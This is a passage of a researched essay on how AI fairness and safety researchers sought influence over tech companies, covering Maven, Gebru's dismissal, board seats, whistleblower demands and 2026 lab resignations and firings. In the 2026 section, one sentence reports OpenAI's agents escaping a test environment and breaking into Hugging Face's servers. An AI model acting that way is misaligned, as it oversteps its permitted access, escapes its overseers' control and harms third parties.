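Here *p* is the share of the group who would reoffend, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the software labels high-risk. If *p* differs between the groups, an engineer can equalize the false positive rates only by letting *v* or *t* differ. No one can determine mathematically which inequality is worse, so someone has to choose between them.

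A system can also have equal error rates and still be unjust. Whittaker and colleagues describe a change to ICE's risk assessment software, revealed in 2018, that made it recommend detention for every immigrant in custody. Such software has a false positive rate of 100 percent for every nationality. Comparing groups would not reveal the injustice, which lies in what the agency wanted the software to do.

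AI Now's researchers asked who decides what a system is for, and they thought the usual checks on those people were failing. Trade secrecy kept outsiders from examining the systems, government regulation was weak, and company ethics codes relied on the public trusting management. But employees might learn about a project before the public did, and a company needed their labor to complete it. Whittaker and colleagues saw workers as a way to hold companies to account, especially while other means were missing.

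They recommended that companies:

- tell workers what they are building;
- let them refuse a project on grounds of conscience without punishment;
- protect organizers and whistleblowers;
- put rank-and-file employees on the board of directors.

They also asked for more funding for labor organizing, lawsuits and community groups.

A year later, the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* went further by calling for engineers to have the right to contest harmful uses of their work, as well as to refuse it. It also applied the argument to people subject to AI systems, such as warehouse workers whose productivity targets come from software, and recommended that they negotiate those targets through unions. The institute had asked for strict regulation of face recognition in 2018, and now called for a halt to its use in policing, schools and employment until adequate rules existed.

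The argument depends on employees knowing about harmful projects and being willing to oppose them. There is reason to doubt both conditions, because Google hid Dragonfly from nearly all its staff, and most of the 2018 letters were signed by only a small share of a company's employees.

### Objections to relying on workers

Executives had objected that protesting employees lacked a democratic mandate, and AI Now's own data strengthen that objection. Whittaker and colleagues report that women were only 10 percent of Google's AI research staff and 15 percent of Facebook's. They also complain of a wide cultural gap between engineers and the people whose lives their systems affect. If engineers gained a veto over products, power would move from executives to another small, well-paid and unrepresentative group.

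The signers of the Maven letter had a partial answer. Google's users live all over the world, so the voters of one country cannot speak for everyone whose data the company holds. Google had also entered military work without public debate. This shows that Google's executives lacked a mandate from those users too, but it does not give the employees one.

A better reply is that a worker who refuses a project withdraws only her own labor and leaves the final decision to elected officials. This reply is less convincing when a few people have rare skills, or when employees demand that the company cancel the contract. AI Now's researchers also wanted government regulation and a right for communities to reject face recognition, so they were not proposing that engineers decide alone.

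Critics can also object that an engineer sees too little of a project to judge it. The institute conceded in 2019 that engineers often do not know how a company will use their work, since the same object recognition model could be used for disaster relief or weapons targeting. It concluded that companies should tell engineers how their work will be used. A critic might instead conclude that the decision belongs to managers and officials who see the whole program.

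More disclosure would help with ordinary commercial products, but less with a partly classified program such as Maven. Employees who see a project's risks more clearly than its benefits may reject too much. Executives have the opposite bias because they see the revenue. A company that hears from both groups may judge better than one that hears from only one.

### Google's external AI council

In 2019 some fairness and ethics scholars agreed to advise Google formally, and others helped end the arrangement. Google's Kent Walker announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26 at a conference in San Francisco. The company hoped outside experts would help it avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble, according to MIT Technology Review (2019).

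The council had eight members, listed in ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Three had worked on the ethics or social effects of computing: the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti. The others included William Burns, a former diplomat, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times a year and write reports on Google's AI projects. Its subjects included face recognition and fairness in machine learning, according to Exeter College, Oxford's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google’s Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019).

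On April 1 a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published a petition against James's appointment. They objected to her views, which they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed, according to Common Dreams (2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some people also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company developed autonomous systems for the defense industry.

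Acquisti resigned from the council. On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it. Google said in a note added to Walker's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. Whittaker praised the petitioners for rejecting what she called "ethics-washing", the use of ethics as public relations.

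The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member, but the company closed the whole council. Bryson (2019) regretted the result in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*. She wrote that the members had expected to spend a full day of their first meeting testing Google's proposed policy on face recognition, which was at least a quarter of the time Google was asking of them that year.

A conservative member might have made the council's advice more credible to Google's many conservative users. The petitioners answered that AI systems could harm the groups whose rights James opposed, so her appointment put those groups at a disadvantage whenever the council discussed harm. Both arguments hold only if the council mattered. It had no announced power to stop a project, and four meetings a year would have given its members little time to learn about the company's work. But outside experts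 would have examined a face recognition policy before Google adopted it, at a time when Amazon was refusing to change its own.

Four months earlier, AI Now had recommended external ethics boards, along with employee seats on the board of directors and independent monitoring. Google offered an external board without the employee seats or the monitoring, and chose the members itself. As the petition shows, employees could defeat an ethics body they considered illegitimate, but they could not make Google create a better one. Later that month, Whittaker told colleagues that Google was retaliating against her for organizing.

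### Timnit Gebru's departure

By 2020 Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. That autumn she and several colleagues wrote a paper on large language models, the kind of software later used in chatbots. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training data, and produced fluent text that readers could mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was building such models for its own products.

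Gebru said that managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors, without properly explaining why. She replied with conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper and how they reached their decision. If Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. On December 2, 2020, while she was on vacation, the company cut off her access and told her that her employment had ended. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

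Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had not met the company's standards. He wrote that the authors had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, though Google required two weeks. In his account, Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and the company had accepted her resignation. Google made the resignation effective immediately because of an email she had sent to an internal group for women. In it she had told colleagues to stop working on diversity documents, which she said changed nothing.

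Gebru and Google agree on the conditions she set for staying and on how quickly she was removed. They disagree on whether her offer to discuss a leaving date was a resignation, and on whether the review of her paper was fair. Google's decision to end her employment immediately is hard to describe as her choice, even if she had offered to leave later. Colleagues disputed Dean's explanation of the deadline, saying Google often approved papers at short notice.

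After Gebru's dismissal, more than 2,600 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter supporting her. Sundar Pichai apologized for the distrust the episode had caused, though not for the decision, and Google later promised to change how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures. Gebru did not get her job back. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had been searching her own emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its security rules by moving confidential files outside the company.

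About two-thirds as many employees signed in support of Gebru as had signed against Maven, but their demand was harder for Google to meet. In 2018 Google could satisfy its critics by letting one contract expire. Reinstating Gebru would have required it to admit that its managers were wrong and accept that a researcher could openly defy them over work on an important product. Labor law gave her little protection because it does not cover supervisors, and Google could have argued that she was one.

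Google failed to suppress the paper, which appeared in March 2021 and became far better known because of the dispute. Gebru founded an independent research institute that December and later became a prominent critic of the AI safety community. Her visible dissent gave her more influence outside Google, though she lost influence inside it. A less famous researcher would have found it harder to get press attention and foundation funding.

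The episode also changed how some people saw corporate research on fairness. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) summarizes several articles about it. The title of one, by Whittaker and Alex Hanna, a member of Gebru's team, called Gebru's exit evidence of "a Crisis in AI". Google had hired Gebru after she helped to expose flaws in its competitors' products, but it was less tolerant when she criticized a technology it was developing itself.

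### How many fairness researchers took part

No one has counted the fairness researchers who joined the campaigns. The identifiable ones are a handful of organizers and authors and some of the people who signed letters. Most of the field published work on data, algorithms and definitions of fairness, and much of that work was useful to the companies. By the end of 2018, IBM, Google, Microsoft and Facebook had all announced tools for detecting or reducing bias. Whittaker and colleagues report that IBM's included nine algorithms from fairness researchers.

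Critics worried that fairness tools would let companies declare the problem of bias solved. But a researcher who helps a lender lower its error rates may do more for its next thousand applicants than another petition would, and she may need the lender's data to do it. Fairness researchers who stayed out of the protests may have done so for this reason rather than from indifference or fear.

Companies also funded academics. In March 2019, shortly before the researchers' letter about its face recognition software, Amazon announced a joint program with the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, to fund university research on fairness in AI. Each promised up to $10 million over three years. The agency chose the recipients, which limited Amazon's control over any one project, but a researcher who hoped for a later grant still had a reason to be careful about criticizing the company.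 The MacArthur Foundation, a charity, supported AI Now's 2018 report, although two of the report's authors also worked at Google and Microsoft.

Such ties did not always keep people quiet. Gebru worked for Microsoft when she published an audit that embarrassed the company, and Crawford, who also worked there, signed the letter against Maven. But that letter directed its demands at Google and mentioned Microsoft's and Amazon's military contracts only in passing. The Google, Microsoft and Facebook employees who signed the letter about police sales addressed it to Amazon. Like the safety researchers who had campaigned against autonomous weapons, most of these signers were putting pressure on an institution that did not pay them.

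## How safety researchers sought influence inside labs

While some fairness researchers were backing petitions, many people in AI safety were trying to get concerned people into the laboratories. They expected the most dangerous AI to come from a few companies, probably years later, and they wanted a say there by then. Their plan had roughly four steps:

1. Place people who worry about catastrophic risk in or near the labs, as researchers, advisers or directors.
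2. Let them earn respect through good research.
3. Use that standing to persuade the few people who run each lab.
4. Have sound policies ready before anyone builds a dangerous system.

No one published the plan in quite this form, but its parts appear in the career advice, talks and deals of the time.

### Career advice and field building

In May 2018, as Google employees were resigning over Maven, the effective altruist careers organization 80,000 Hours released Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), an interview with the director of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Dafoe said his community was struggling to build "a career pipeline" that matched talented people with suitable problems. He told listeners to read widely, pick a question that fitted their skills, and look for a sympathetic professor or a post at an institute like his own. Most of this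 advice concerned research rather than jobs at AI companies. Following it would produce experts whom labs and governments could consult later.

Daniel Dewey, who ran grants on AI risk at the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, explained in a 2017 talk why the work was urgent. He did not want people "making up their strategies on the fly, in a panic" when powerful AI arrived, and he put the chance of such AI arriving by 2036 at more than 10 percent. He was paying for professors, doctoral students and workshops so that a profession of AI safety research would exist by then. He doubted that anyone in his position could slow AI down, because too much money was behind it.

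Dewey also praised a joint project by the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind. In their method, a system tries several behaviors, people rate them, and the system learns from the ratings. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots to follow instructions, so safety researchers shaped how the industry builds its products. But the method also made chatbots much easier to sell, which sped up the competition many of those researchers feared.

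### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that the money might do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" its partnership with OpenAI.

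Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to any company that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Such companies could employ safety researchers, make the subject respectable, and shape policy if powerful AI seemed near. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

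Open Philanthropy was also willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied risk. Hoffman (2017) questioned the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. One suggestion was that Open Philanthropy had money to spend and nobody else could absorb so much. Hoffman replied that this would contradict the funder's own explanation.

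According to OpenAI, Karnofsky was one of its four directors by February 2018. A director can ask questions, see confidential plans and vote, but he cannot decide what hundreds of researchers do each day. Karnofsky was also close to the people he was overseeing. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had also relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which labs were leading. These relationships gave Karnofsky access a stranger would not have had, but they would have made it harder for him to confront the lab in public.

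Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance. It had promised to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, but there is little public information about the answer. In 2021, Karnofsky left OpenAI's board and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. The Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic the same year.

### DeepMind's terms of sale

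Demis Hassabis and his co-founders tried to secure their influence by contract when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, reports that they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to one, and also agreed that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology. If DeepMind built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person in every area, the board would govern it.

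The ethics board included Larry Page, one of Google's founders, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. It met only once, in 2015.

DeepMind may have had a stronger arrangement with Google. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, that gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology. One of his sources thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its owner. Another said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer questions about the agreement, and it is unclear whether this was the same board that met in 2015. The agreement would apply only once AGI existed, so it offered no help with ordinary disputes before then.

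One such dispute came in November 2018, less than two weeks after the Google walkout, when Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division. DeepMind, which had worked with British hospitals, had promised in 2016 never to link patients' data to Google accounts or products. It gave the hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent. By then one member of the division's outside review panel had resigned, reportedly because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. Its chairman disagreed, noting that members were free to speak publicly.

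The founders had also tried to break away from Google in 2017. Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. Hassabis still had considerable influence, which Hodson attributes to Page's sympathy, good publicity and, above all, the loyalty of Hassabis's researchers. If Google upset him, it risked losing hundreds of people to its competitors.

When Hassabis recommended "soft influence" to AI researchers in 2019, few of them had his leverage. Google's leaders listened to him partly because his staff might leave with him if he quit. A junior researcher who tried the same approach would have had little to rely on besides her arguments.

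The condition on military use seems to have lasted about ten years, longer than the AI Principles that Google adopted after the Maven petition. Its wording is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or found a way around it. It is also unclear who could have enforced it, since Google was DeepMind's only shareholder. In 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement in which Google dropped its ban on weapons work. According to Lovely, Hassabis denied to Time magazine that he was compromising to keep working on AGI, and cited the uncertain state of the world.

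Hassabis may have changed his mind for good reasons, but the arrangement relied on him to object. Once he agreed with Google, nobody else at DeepMind had the power to invoke it. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, the DeepMind researcher Alex Turner tried in 2026 to stop Google from opening its models to nearly any military use, failed, and resigned.

### Leung's case for leadership by companies

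Jade Leung, a doctoral student who worked with Dafoe at Oxford, made the fullest argument for relying on the labs. She gave it as a talk at an effective altruism conference in late 2018, a few months after Google's retreat from Maven. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argues that states are badly equipped to lead at first, that private labs are better placed, and that labs can have an incentive to lead well. She used "governance" to mean the norms, processes and institutions that get many actors to solve a shared problem, in this case worldwide.

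She accepted the usual reasons for letting states lead: only they have political legitimacy and can pass laws, and they exist partly to provide public goods. But AI crosses the borders where national laws stop, and it changes faster than legislatures do. Most governments also lack the expertise to judge where AI is heading. She expected them either to clamp down too early out of fear or to act too late.

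Lab staff, by contrast, see new results first, so they can foresee problems and adjust rules quickly. Large technology companies also have the advantage of already operating in many countries.

Her third proposition needed the most defense, and she did not base it on executives' good intentions. She assumed that companies pursue profit and gave several reasons why profit might still lead them to behave well:

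- **Regulation is expensive.** Biotechnology companies have lost money to product bans and export controls. A company can avoid such rules by doing beforehand what a sensible regulator would require.
- **Backlash is expensive.** A company that offends the public can lose customers, users and employees.
- **Companies already govern themselves in places.** DNA synthesis firms began screening orders for dangerous sequences before the US government adopted the practice as policy. IBM and others helped set early standards for encryption.
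- **Companies need a functioning world.** They cannot sell anything if AI destroys markets or political order.

Leung called backlash the more important of the first two in the case of AI. She cited Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which had recently faced anger "from the public and from employees" and had responded to it. She wanted to strengthen this kind of pressure. Her case for trusting companies to lead depended on somebody protesting when they went wrong. She would have lost one of her main reasons for optimism if every worried employee had relied on quiet persuasion.

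The evidence was also mixed. Google had let the Maven contract lapse, but Amazon and Microsoft had mostly defended theirs. When the moderator raised the Google letter and asked why the companies had responded differently, Leung said she was unsure how optimistic to be given so few cases. She recalled that a few months earlier she had been "pretty skeptical" that technical researchers could affect company strategy, and she did not say that Google's decision had changed her mind. She said some companies care about their public image, while others "just don't" and can get away with it.

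Her two views are compatible if public anger influences companies more than researchers' advice does. But many of her listeners hoped to be the researchers giving that advice, and her doubt applied to the third step of the plan, in which respected insiders persuade the leaders.

Another questioner pointed out that nobody elects an AI lab. Leung answered that one might accept less democracy in return for speed and expertise. She also thought it helped that only a handful of labs mattered, because people could identify the founders and lobby them individually. But she said she had not worked out what anyone could do if a lab then went the wrong way, and she asked the audience to bring her solutions.

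Leung's other reasons have weaknesses too. A company can avoid expensive regulation by behaving well, but lobbying for weak rules may be cheaper. In 2026 Anthropic, which former OpenAI safety researchers had helped to found, privately circulated a draft federal AI bill. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticizes the bill for letting only one cabinet secretary ask only one court to halt a dangerous model, and for limiting what states could require. He understands why Anthropic did not want to give federal officials broad powers after its fights with the Trump administration. The company has also promised to rewrite the passage about states. Even so, a safety-minded company was shaping regulation early, as Leung had hoped, and people who shared its worries thought its bill was dangerously weak.

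Each lab would suffer in a catastrophe, but each may also gain by moving a little faster than its rivals. The claim that companies need a functioning world does not account for this competition. Leung wanted governance to solve shared problems of this kind, which a company cannot solve by pursuing its own interests.

Leung's talk is best read as an argument about who should act first. She did not think action by companies was enough. She said that legislation required governments and that outside groups were better at checking whether companies kept their promises. She told Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, that her program had no firm policy recommendations yet.

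### The OpenAI board in 2023

OpenAI seemed to have the recourse that Leung could not find. By 2023 its commercial arm was worth tens of billions of dollars, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it and could dismiss the chief executive. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors.

On November 17, 2023, four OpenAI directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism.

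Altman was back within five days. The directors gave staff and investors almost no details about why they had fired him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, a director, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats in the settlement.

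The dispute was only partly about safety, though many people remember it as a defeat for AI safety. The interim chief executive said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information, including about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. By her account, they could not oversee safety because they could not trust what he told them.

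The episode shows that a board seat gives less power than it appears to on paper. The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, but they could not run an AI lab without its researchers, whom they had not persuaded beforehand. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned share sale would have let them sell stock at a company valuation of about $86 billion. More than 90 percent of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman was reinstated, whereas about 4 percent of Google's workforce had signed the Maven letter.

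### Departures and the "Right to Warn"

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI smarter than people. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. Leike had followed the plan of seeking influence inside a lab about as well as anyone could. He had a respected research record, a senior post and a public promise of resources, but still could not get what he thought the work required.

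The same month, reporters revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

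On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them did not give their names. They asked AI companies to:

1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
2. create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent body;
3. support open criticism by current and former employees;
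4. not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. Google's Maven protesters had faced a similar gap in labor law. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

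The signers, who were insiders, asked for the right to take their concerns outside the companies when persuasion failed. Their request left decisions about AI development with the companies. They had more in common with the organizers of the Google walkout than with Karnofsky because they acted together, in public, and asked for protection from retaliation.

### Public warnings in 2026

By the summer of 2026, lab employees were speaking out in much larger numbers. *Pacing the Frontier*, published that July with the signatures of 1,171 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. The first signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Signing carried less risk than signing the Maven letter had, because executives also signed and the request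 was addressed to the government.

That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that important employees who remained at Anthropic publicly backed the warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations of this kind. According to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), employees at several labs met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development.

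Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and for permanent outside evaluators inside the labs. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's.

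This is the clearest recent case of labs adopting something that safety-minded employees had wanted, though the order of events does not prove that employees caused it. Amodei pointed to the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models, and Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks. Private argument inside the labs, a public resignation and an alarming accident all added to the pressure for the change.

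### The firings of October 2026

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems' reasoning, and Wang had helped with *Pacing the Frontier*.

Chan (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR as the reason but gave no details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He and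 his colleagues said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

Korbak added that he received nothing in writing and that a guard walked him out of the building. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said managers told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. OpenAI later said there had been a more serious breach of trust but did not describe it.

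Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts. A company may have legal reasons not to describe an employee's misconduct, and an employee can both raise alarms and mishandle documents. Public criticism alone was probably not the reason, because more than a thousand lab employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Korbak had openly written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. Close contact with outside evaluators seems a likelier source of the conflict. But OpenAI has not given its evidence, so other employees have to guess which conversations are safe.

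In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board members, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let safety researchers talk openly with people elsewhere. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that a research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Zvi points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was true. Korbak had feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI instead named METR as one of four embedded assessors, which is some evidence that the agreement was sincere.

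### Leaving or staying

On October 8, the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to quit frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the excuse that a less responsible company or country would otherwise get there first, because he thinks none of them is ready. He could also offer researchers jobs at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded that is trying to build safe AI without shareholders. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

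Some safety researchers had already left the labs. Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He thinks politicians will not restrain AI while the public cannot see what the labs are doing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned after concluding that the company was not careful enough, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

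Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons" to stay, above all the information and resources that insiders have. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for example, needed someone at OpenAI who understood the systems and would explain them. If everyone like Korbak leaves, evaluators will have to work with people who care less about the evaluators' findings. Benton reports that his former colleagues worry about being replaced by such people.

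Insiders can also affect the models directly. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help design the character of its Claude models and the document that describes it (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Employees could not do this work through a petition, and a company has good reason to welcome it because customers want a well-behaved model.

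Insiders have had the most success influencing research methods and procedures, such as learning from human feedback, OpenAI's exit agreements and the use of outside evaluators. They have had much less success with decisions that would lose a company money or weaken its competitive position. Even the exit agreements changed only after someone gave up a large sum of money and the press reported it, and Google kept its promise about military use only until Hassabis no longer wanted to insist on it.

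Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours in 2018, now wants staff at AI companies to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He calls what such pressure has achieved "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it. He says it works because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that their researchers will decide they work for the bad guys and leave.

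## Why safety researchers mostly kept out of labor politics

Nobody outside Google can say how many AI safety researchers signed the Maven letter. Employees circulated it inside the company, and Shane and Wakabayashi reported the number of signers but not their names. Google employees first signed such a letter publicly in November 2018, when they released the second Dragonfly letter, as BuzzFeed News' *Google Workers Openly Ask Bosses To Cancel The Company's Secret, Censored Search* noted. The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018) describes that letter's first eleven signers as engineers, managers and researchers, but these titles don't show who was worried about AI catastrophe.

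The New York Times' *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google* (2018) reported that DeepMind employees had protested the Maven contract and that the lab's executives said they completely opposed military and surveillance work. But DeepMind employed people in many fields, so this is weak evidence about its safety researchers.

Safety figures outside the companies spoke well of the protests. Two of them discussed Maven on the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* podcast in August 2018. Jessica Cussins, a policy specialist at the institute, credited Google's employees with changing the company's conduct. Allan Dafoe of Oxford said that many AI researchers had "real political convictions" and would complain or change employers if their work troubled them. But Google's staff and the Tech Workers Coalition did the organizing, and no safety organization is known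 to have taken part.

In 2018 and 2019, people in AI safety gave some of the reasons for keeping out of labor politics. Years later, critics, including several inside the safety community, suggested others.

### Attention to future systems

Dafoe told the podcast that his program was "primarily focused on the highest stakes governance challenges". He meant those posed by AI that might transform wealth, power and world order, perhaps decades later. By that standard, software that labels trucks in drone footage was minor. But he also spoke at length about current issues, including surveillance, inequality and autonomous weapons.

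He considered the race for AI the most important issue. If every company and country fears falling behind, each has a reason to give up some privacy or safety for speed. A protest at one company does little to change that incentive, and another company did take over Google's work on Maven. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes a common stereotype in which safety people think that economic competition puts the future partly beyond anyone's control, while ethics people think that humans have a great deal of control and should answer for what they build. Anyone who held the first view would have expected little from a petition.

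Concern for the future can also be a reason to support protesting workers. If a few companies were going to build the most dangerous systems, it already mattered in 2018 whether employees could make those companies turn down projects. A focus on the long term therefore explains safety researchers' lack of interest in drone footage better than their lack of interest in workers' power.

### Politics and publicity

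Safety advocates now often say they fear making AI risk a partisan issue. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, said that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that his movement had to avoid this "at all costs". In 2018 Dafoe expressed a milder worry, that if the public lost trust in AI, political movements might restrict it in ways that did not serve the public.

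The tech worker movement had grown quickly after Donald Trump's election, and several of its campaigns opposed his immigration policy. A safety organization that joined them would have taken a side in American party politics. Avoiding this would have been a sensible reason to stay away, but there is little direct evidence that safety organizations reasoned this way in 2018.

Better evidence comes from February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic unless the company dropped its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was then attending a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, told the audience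 that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket". Russell said the association would probably poll its members on a statement backing Anthropic.

Turner says that neither the poll nor the statement happened. An official of the association gave him several reasons, including a lack of time before the Pentagon's deadline. Turner later suggested that Russell contact Google privately, which would avoid the political consequences of opposing Trump in public. This is only Turner's account, and he withheld most private messages. If it is right, safety figures could be reluctant to enter a political fight even over a subject they were known for, and even when they did not work for an AI company.

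### Access, money and friendship

Many safety researchers valued their access to the labs, and a public quarrel could have ended it. Their good relations with companies also shaped how they talked about them. In the month that reporters revealed Dragonfly, Dafoe praised Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a good corporate citizen for its careful work on self-driving cars and its support for research on fairness and on understanding neural networks. He called DeepMind "a real leader in safety, ethics, and AI for good". He thought outsiders should make good conduct the norm by praising companies that behaved well and criticizing those that did not, which could work only if the companies cared what people like him thought.

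The suggestion that money and friendship kept safety researchers quiet comes mainly from later critics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a survey of 17 prominent safety experts on their community's mistakes. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when their actions look the same as "deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan of METR said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

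The safety community had personal ties to AI companies. For example, people involved in Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shared a house and had family connections. But nobody is known to have cited these ties as a reason for staying out of the 2018 protests. Some fairness researchers protested even though they also had jobs or grants from technology companies, so money cannot be the whole explanation.

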